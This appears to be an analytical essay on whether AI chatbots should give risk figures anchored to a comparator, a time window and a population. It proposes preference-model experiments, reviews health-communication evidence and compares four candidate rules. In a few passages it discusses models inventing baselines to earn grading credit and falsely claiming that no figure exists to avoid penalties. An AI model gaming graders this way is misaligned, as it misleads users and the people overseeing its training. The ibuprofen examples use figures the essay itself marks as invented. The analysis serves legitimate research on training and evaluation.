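Researchers could start by scoring the same answers with and without each of three anchors: the comparator, the time window and the population. They could write a complete risk statement for each of, say, 200 questions, half of them outside health, and check every figure. They would then remove the anchors in every combination, which gives eight versions of each answer, including the complete one. They would replace each removed anchor with a true but irrelevant detail of the same length, so that a bias toward longer or shorter answers couldn't affect the result.

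Several preference models would score all eight versions, and people would choose between pairs of them. For the preference models, the analysis could be as simple as:

Score = a + b₁C + b₂T + b₃P

C, T and P are 1 if the answer includes the comparator, time window or population, respectively, and 0 if it doesn't, and a is a separate starting score for each question. A negative b₂ would mean that the preference model gives answers lower scores for including a time window. This would be an error in the model if people prefer answers with a time window. But if people also rate those answers lower, the model reflects their preferences correctly, and changing it would mean overriding the judgments of the people who supply the data.

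The researchers could use the same answers to measure how much graders penalize errors. They would make extra copies in which the baseline is ten times too high and give graders the original source. The marks graders award for a correct baseline would estimate b in the earlier formula, and the marks they deduct for a wrong one would estimate c.

A second part would compare copies of one model saved after it has learned to predict text, after it has learned from example answers, and after preference training. The earliest copy tends to continue a text instead of answering, so its prompt would first need a few sample questions and answers that contain no risk statements. If answers to 400 questions included the time window 30% of the time before preference training and 20% after it, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would be about 4 to 16 percentage points.

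| Explanation | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the sources | The earliest copy omits anchors as often as the finished model | Most omissions appear only after later training |
| A preference for vague answers | Preference models favour incomplete answers, and omissions rise after preference training | Preference models favour complete answers |
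| Penalties for error | Omissions fall when the prompt supplies verified figures | The model omits supplied figures just as often |
| Caution | After later training, the model omits more about the drug than the suitcase | It omits equally often for both |
| Short questions | Anchors appear when the user gives an age and a period | Omissions stay the same |

If omissions rise after preference training, the preference model isn't necessarily the cause, because developers may also teach caution at that stage. To isolate the preference model's effect, researchers could retrain it with Bharadwaj and colleagues' method, using rejected answers that lack a baseline or time horizon. They would then train two copies of the same language model, one with the original preference model and one with the retrained version. If the second copy includes more baselines and time horizons without more wrong figures,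 preference training can reduce the omissions, even if they began in the source texts.

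## Whether models should be required to state anchored absolute risks

Even if developers can train models to include baselines and time windows, that doesn't settle whether they should require it. A requirement could be a written rule for a model's behaviour, marks in a grading rubric, or a law. In each case, the argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. Numbers help people understand risks.
2. People understand an absolute risk with all three anchors better than the alternatives.
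3. People who understand a risk better make better decisions.
4. A sound number exists.
5. Stating the number costs little.
6. Findings from health leaflets also hold for conversations with chatbots and for other subjects.

Therefore, models should always state an absolute risk with its comparator, time window and population.

The conclusion that models should always state anchored absolute risks is wrong if a premise fails for one common kind of question. The weaker claim that models should usually state these risks can still be true if there are exceptions.

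### Numbers and understanding

The claim that numbers help has the strongest evidence. Trevena and colleagues report an accuracy ratio of 1.7 for numerical estimates, based on 16 of the 86 trials then in Cochrane's review of decision aids. The effect was larger when the aids gave the estimates in numbers rather than words.

The 2024 update of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues) pooled 209 trials with 107,698 participants. In the 25 trials that measured it, people who used a decision aid were 1.94 times as likely to judge the risks accurately as people who received usual care (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 2.34). They also scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests. The ratio is relative, so the absolute gain depends on how many people judge the risks accurately without an aid. It could mean a rise from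 30% to 58%, or from 10% to 19%.

The newer figure also doesn't isolate the effect of numbers, because a decision aid also sets out the options and helps people work out what matters to them. "Usual care" in these trials also varied, from general information to nothing. The older ratio of 1.7 is more relevant to the premise because it concerns numerical estimates specifically.

Studies comparing numbers with words support the same conclusion. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomised trials and found that common verbal labels led people to overestimate the risk of side effects. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (2021) covers 33 studies. The average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% between studies, and of "common" from 34% to 71%.

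*Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* (2020) reports two randomised trials in which the presentation and framing of the numbers did not affect how well biomedical students and consumers understood the summaries. The trials compared different ways of presenting numbers, so they give more reason to doubt that a change of format will help much than to doubt the value of giving numbers.

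### Grading the anchors one by one

The experiments support some parts of a complete risk statement much better than others:

| Part of the statement | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risks with and without the exposure, instead of a relative risk alone | Dozens of experiments on how large an effect looks, with mixed results on comprehension | Strong against exaggeration, moderate for understanding |
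| Time window | A few experiments, mostly on heart disease | Weak |
| Population | Expert consensus, anecdotes and a survey about rain | Weak |

The evidence is strongest for requiring the comparator. In the experiment on the BBC News website, some readers saw only "50%" and had to work out the two absolute risks, while others read the absolute risks and had to recall them. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* reports that the median error for the higher risk, 19 in 100, was 11 points among readers who had to work it out and zero among those who had read it. This comparison is a little unfair, since someone can remember "19 in 100" without understanding it. But a chatbot's user can scroll back to the figure, so much of the benefit comes from having the right number on the screen.

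The BBC's absolute version still gave no time period. It reported that 19 in 100 people who ate few mushrooms "were diagnosed" with mild cognitive impairment, which a reader could easily have taken as a lifetime risk. The underlying study was cross-sectional, so it counted how many people had the condition at one time. The experiment supports stating absolute risks, but it didn't test the effect of stating a time period.

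A rule should require the risk in both situations, such as 5 in 100 without treatment and 4 in 100 with it, or the baseline and the absolute difference. Requiring only a baseline beside a relative risk is not enough. Trevena, Bonner and colleagues (2021), in *Current Challenges When Using Numbers in Patient Decision Aids*, advise against relative risks even when a baseline is given, because the baseline brings no advantage. In a 1993 study that the BBC paper cites, only 28% of patients who saw a baseline and a relative change could identify the absolute benefit.

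There is very little evidence on time windows. Benda and colleagues found only one result on how the time window affects people's intentions, which they considered too little to support a conclusion. The one result on how effective a treatment seems came from a smoking cessation study that compared one month with twelve. More people relapse over twelve months, so the probability of success changed along with the time window.

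Naming the population has little experimental support either. When Vromans and colleagues gave patients a number, adding the matching group did not significantly change the accuracy of the patients' estimates.

The case for these two anchors, the period and the group, rests more on what the numbers mean than on experiments. Without a period, "a 7% risk" could be any of several claims, some true and some false, so the problem is ambiguity rather than readability. Cochrane's reviewers similarly write that there are "strong logical arguments" for not reporting relative effects alone. Logic alone is enough to conclude that an answer needs to specify the period and the group somewhere, but not that repeating them in every sentence helps. A single heading above a list of risks might work just as well.

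### From understanding to decisions

Evidence that better formats lead to better decisions is much weaker. None of the 83 comparisons in Cochrane's review of formats measured behaviour. Benda and colleagues gathered 94 findings on behaviour and intentions, but many concern only what people said they would do, because few studies track what they did. In the German OptRisk trial, which did track behaviour, the type of display made no difference to whether patients followed their lifestyle or medication plans three months later. The companion review by Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, found much stronger evidence that formats change how people perceive a single risk than that they change intentions or behaviour.

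The format of a risk statement changes hypothetical choices. In the 1993 study, 57% of patients chose a medicine when its benefit was given in relative terms, compared with 15% when it was given in absolute terms. In a later study of doctors, 94% agreed that a drug was effective after reading the relative reduction in deaths, and 68% agreed after reading the equivalent absolute reduction of 2 percentage points.

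These gaps show that wording influenced people's choices, but they don't show which group chose well. Someone who takes a daily pill for a small benefit isn't making a mistake if the benefit matters a lot to them and the pill bothers them little. Cochrane's reviewers are therefore unsure whether relative risk reductions help or hinder people in choosing what fits their values.

A fairer test is whether people make informed choices that match what they care about. Stacey and colleagues found that people who used decision aids were 1.75 times as likely to do so (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13), based on 21 trials and with moderate certainty. They regretted their decisions about as much as other people did. This evidence is the best support for the premise, but many aids include exercises that help people clarify their values, which a chatbot does not provide by adding "over ten years"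 to a sentence.

Some evidence also weighs against the premise. Benda and colleagues concluded from two findings, with moderate confidence, that describing the effect of screening in numbers instead of words doesn't change people's intentions to be screened.

Supporters of a requirement could drop the claim about decisions and argue that people deserve to know what a warning means, whatever they then do. A patient who would have taken a statin anyway may not choose better after learning that it prevents 5 heart attacks per 100 people, but they know what they agreed to. This argument seems sound, but it justifies a few extra words more easily than a serious drawback, such as many wrong figures.

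### When there is no sound number

Experts with plenty of time sometimes can't find usable figures. *Development of a patient decision aid for type 2 diabetes mellitus* (Tichler, Hertroijs and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch website that compares treatments from lifestyle changes to insulin. The project took almost two and a half years and involved patients, doctors, nurses and a pharmacist. The website met 33 of the 45 quality criteria that applied to it, and most of the 12 it failed concerned the probabilities of outcomes. The developers explained that there are "no definitive numerical values" for the outcomes of treatment.

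The website gives each treatment's average effect on HbA1c, a blood test that reflects blood sugar over the past few months. A patient can see which drug lowers the test result most, but not how many of 100 patients like them would avoid a heart attack by taking it.

The Dutch case shows that definitive figures can be missing for a very common disease, but a figure can be useful without being definitive. There is no definitive figure for processed meat and bowel cancer either, yet a range of about 0.4 to 1.3 extra cases per 100 people is still useful. A result from one large trial, with its population, period and margin of error, might have served diabetes patients better than no probability.

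The chatbot warning "AI can make mistakes" is an unanchored risk statement, since it gives no rate, period or type of question. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual advice to state absolute risks assumes a limited set of actions with countable outcomes. People can ask a chatbot anything, and its answers vary, so nobody can reliably quantify how often a prompt leads to harm. The paper recommends showing users the situations in which harm is likely to arise.

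This claim is right about a user's next question but too strong in general. Researchers can choose a defined set of conversations and count the unsafe answers, as the four-country study of real health conversations did. That gives a rate for those conversations. It isn't the share of users who come to harm, and it may not apply to someone asking about a sprained ankle. This is the reference class problem again, and it doesn't extend to bowel cancer, for which registries count cases every year.

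### Invented baselines

If a rule gives marks for stating a baseline, a model can earn them by making up a figure. The paper on hallucination discussed earlier argues that tests teach models to guess when "I don't know" earns no credit. A rule that demanded a number in every answer would encourage guessing in the same way.

In Jackson and colleagues' experiment on risk words, most of the chatbots usually gave no number until the researchers demanded one. The numbers the chatbots then gave for "rare" were far above the official European range and would mislead someone reading a European medicine label.

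Models reproduce numbers much better when they work from a source. In Ahamed and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT reproduced most of a medical paper's numbers once the prompt pointed to the file. A sensible rule would therefore require models to state each baseline and its source.

An error in the baseline changes the estimated number of extra cases by the same factor. For the contraceptive pills in the 1995 warning, a model that gave the baseline as "1 in 700" instead of "1 in 7,000" would report ten extra blood clots per 7,000 women instead of one.

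One could argue that a rough, made-up baseline is still better than leaving readers to guess. Without a baseline, 97% of the BBC readers got the absolute risks wrong. A chatbot that made up a baseline of 15 in 100 would have been only 4 percentage points off, much closer than the typical reader.

This defence has two problems. First, the readers' guesses fell on both sides of the true figure, with a median of 17 against a true value of 19, so the public as a whole wasn't badly misled. But a popular chatbot that repeats the same wrong baseline could mislead millions of people in the same direction. Second, people know when they are guessing, but they have little reason to doubt a figure like "15 in 100 people over 60", which looks as if somebody counted it.

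### What it costs the reader

#### Length

Adding a baseline and a time window to one risk statement takes perhaps 15 words, or about four seconds of reading. An answer that lists ten side effects would grow by about 150 words if it repeated both for each one. It can avoid most of that by stating them once above a table, in a line such as "Cases per 1,000 adults over one year, with the drug and with a placebo".

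Whole decision aids add little time to consultations either. Stacey and colleagues found that consultations lasted 1.5 minutes longer when the doctor and patient used an aid together (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.2 minutes), but did not last longer when the patient had used it beforehand.

#### Difficulty with numbers

*Communicating benefits, risks and uncertainties* (2023), a guide from the UK's Patient Information Forum, tells writers always to put a statistic beside words such as "rare", because people interpret the words so differently. It gives this advice even though it also warns that 6 in 10 people aged 16 to 65 can't understand health information that requires numeracy, which seems like a strong reason to use words.

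People with low numeracy can benefit from well-presented numbers. *Why Breast Cancer Risk by the Numbers Is Not Enough* (2015) tested an interactive aid on 34 women in New York. Among those with low numeracy, the share with an accurate idea of their risk rose from 46% to 70%. The study had no control group, and the rise across all the women, from 52% to 70%, could have been due to chance (p = 0.10). The gap between the women's own estimates and their calculated risk shrank significantly for five-year risk but not for lifetime risk.

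*Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026) reports that icon arrays, which typically show 100 small figures with the affected ones highlighted, improve understanding even among people with very low numeracy. Most people also seem to want numbers. In 10 of the 12 samples in the review of verbal probabilities, the majority preferred them, either alone or with words. Low numeracy is therefore a reason to state the risk more simply, as "2 in 100" instead of "a hazard ratio of 1.3", rather than to leave out the figure.

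#### Anxiety

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2017), the previous edition of the Cochrane review, found no apparent difference in anxiety between people who used decision aids and people who received usual care, which is some evidence against the concern that risk figures might frighten people.

Side effects raise a more specific worry, because expecting one can help to bring it on (the nocebo effect). In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026), participants in one experiment rated their own risk well above the likelihood they had just read. For three of the four medicines, they gave higher ratings when the likelihood appeared as a frequency instead of a percentage, and when the wording focused on people who get the side effect instead of those who don't. Part of the overestimate came from the rating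 scale, which accepted only whole percentages even though two of the stated risks were 0.1% and 0.01%.

This is a reason to choose the wording carefully, but a weak reason to withhold numbers, because participants in Vromans and colleagues' study overestimated their risk much more when they read only a word such as "common". PIF suggests telling readers both how many people in 100 had the side effect and how many didn't.

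#### Emergencies

Someone who describes crushing chest pain needs to read "Call an ambulance now". A baseline would delay that instruction, and a user told that most people with chest pain aren't having a heart attack might decide to wait. The instruction doesn't state how likely anything is, so a rule about risk statements needn't apply to it. The rule should still make clear that urgent instructions come first and that any figures can follow.

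The BBC paper allows a similar exception, suggesting that a relative risk may be appropriate for severe but unlikely harms that people can easily prevent, such as injuries from not wearing a seatbelt. An absolute risk over a longer period could also work, since someone deciding whether to make a habit of wearing a seatbelt needs to know the risk over a lifetime of journeys rather than on one.

Information about a risk can also leave people unsure what to do. Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the usual disclaimer or a set of cards describing the risks of using chatbots for health information. The cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, but people's confidence in deciding when to rely on a chatbot didn't differ significantly (3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards). In their comments, participants often said they would verify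 information but rarely said how. The cards described types of harm rather than probabilities, so the study didn't test anchored risks, but it does suggest that an answer shouldn't drop its practical advice to make room for figures.

#### Deciding on the gist

A deeper objection comes from fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd. According to the theory, people remember both the exact words and numbers (verbatim) and the bottom-line meaning (the gist), but they mostly rely on the gist when they decide. A woman who reads that 5 in 1,000 die of breast cancer without screening and 4 in 1,000 with it may soon forget both figures and remember only that screening helps a little. If she decides on that impression, the exact anchors may seem unnecessary.

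A reader's general impression of a risk comes from the statement she read. "Screening cuts deaths by 20%" would probably leave her thinking that screening helps a lot. A statement that includes the baseline and time horizon can still be useful if she forgets every number in it, as long as the impression she keeps is about right.

The theory is a better argument against giving numbers alone. The Australians who thought a 16% risk of heart disease over five years was safe knew the exact figure but got the gist wrong. Trevena, Bonner and colleagues report that graphs are sometimes better for conveying the gist, and numbers for detail. A chatbot can also put the gist into words, as in "a small increase, from 6 in 100 to 7 in 100 over a lifetime". Including the figures lets readers judge for themselves whether the increase is small.

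### From leaflets to conversations, and beyond health

Most of these studies gave every participant the same prewritten text. A chatbot user chooses the question, can ask another, and may read only the first two lines of the answer. Because users can ask "over how long?", a missing time window is less serious than in a leaflet, but only for those who notice that it is missing. The experiment in which British adults asked chatbots about cancer screening scored only the chatbots' answers, so it doesn't show whether better answers left people better informed.

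The BBC experiment came closest to ordinary reading on a screen, because people saw a real news story and learned about the study only at the end. But it covered only one story, which was about a reduction in risk. Its participants chose to take part, four in five had a degree, and their average age was 52.

Research outside health also gives some support for using numbers over words. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested a scheme that assigns fixed numerical meanings to verbal probabilities, as some organisations do when reporting expert judgements. Among 1,202 participants, numbers, with or without words, produced better agreement with the scheme than words alone, and made it easier to tell low probabilities from high ones. The result doesn't show whether people need a comparator or a time window.

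The BBC paper gives unemployment as a case where absolute numbers may mislead, because "unemployment rises by 18,000" can sound more sensational than a rise of 0.1%. But 18,000 is a count, not an absolute risk, because it is given without the size of the population. Dividing it by the size of the workforce would make it sound much less sensational.

Requiring models to state absolute risks assumes that sound numbers exist, and of the requirement's premises, this one probably varies most between subjects. Insurers and public agencies have records of thousands of floods, burglaries and car crashes, but there may be no useful group of similar cases for a friend's startup or an unusual lawsuit. Some risks also change as people respond to them. For example, last year's rate for a type of online fraud may be a poor guide once criminals have switched to another.

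### Four possible rules

Suppose a user asks, "Is ibuprofen bad for my heart?" and a chatbot answers, "Ibuprofen can raise the risk of a heart attack." The answer gives no absolute risk and no anchors. Here is how it might look under four different rules, with invented figures.

**Always give all the anchors.**

> Of every 10,000 adults who don't take ibuprofen, about 40 have a heart attack within a year. Among similar adults who take it every day, about 52 do.

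This is easy to understand and check. But "adults" includes both 25-year-olds and 75-year-olds, and the user may want two tablets for a headache. The rule would also require figures like these when none exist.

**Give the anchors by default, with stated exceptions.**

> Taking ibuprofen every day slightly raises the risk of a heart attack. Of 10,000 people in their fifties without heart disease, about 30 have a heart attack within a year if they don't take it, and about 39 if they do. I couldn't find reliable figures for occasional use. If you have chest pain now, you should call an ambulance.

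The last two sentences rely on exceptions, one for missing figures and one for emergencies. A developer might add exceptions for users who ask for no numbers and for cases where any reasonable time window gives about the same result.

**Ask for missing facts first.**

> How old are you, have you ever had heart trouble, and how often do you take ibuprofen?

The user's age and heart history could change the answer greatly. Daily use might cause less than one extra heart attack a year per 10,000 healthy 30-year-olds, and 120 per 10,000 people in their seventies who have already had a heart attack. But a user who gets only a question has learned nothing yet and may give up. The model could often give both figures at once and let the user see which group is closer. Asking first makes most sense when the user's details would change the advice and there are too many possible answers to list.

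**Say plainly that no baseline is known.**

> Ibuprofen can raise the risk of a heart attack. I couldn't find a reliable figure for how often people like you have one, so I can't tell you how many extra heart attacks that would mean.

The user learns that the size of the risk is missing, which the original answer obscured. But for ibuprofen, this would be a poor answer if a short search would turn up good figures. The wording should also distinguish a figure the model failed to find from one that nobody has.

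The choice between the first two rules depends partly on how well a model recognises when it lacks a sound figure. Suppose it can find one for 70 of every 100 questions. If it must always give a figure, the other 30 answers will contain an invented or unsuitable one. If the rule allows exceptions, suppose the model recognises 24 of those 30 gaps but also wrongly reports that no figure exists for 7 of the other 70 questions. Then six answers will contain a bad figure instead of 30, and seven will lack a good one. Allowing exceptions seems better in this case because a false baseline looks so convincing.

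Anchors by default is therefore the most defensible of the four rules, provided that its exceptions allow the model to ask a question when the answer depends on the user's reply and to say when no baseline is available. It is also the hardest to enforce, because a grader can see at once whether an answer includes a time window but needs to know the subject to judge whether an exception was justified. A model could learn to write "no reliable figure is available" whenever a search looks difficult, because graders would seldom mark it wrong. To discourage this, developers could regularly sample such answers, have people look for the missing figures, and deduct marks when they find one.

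A trial could randomly assign users to chatbots that follow different rules, ask them a day later what they understood, and find out after three months what they did. If half the users understood the risk correctly under one rule, the trial would need about 800 people per rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 57% under another. Half the questions should concern money, travel or the home, where almost nobody has tested whether a baseline or a time window helps.
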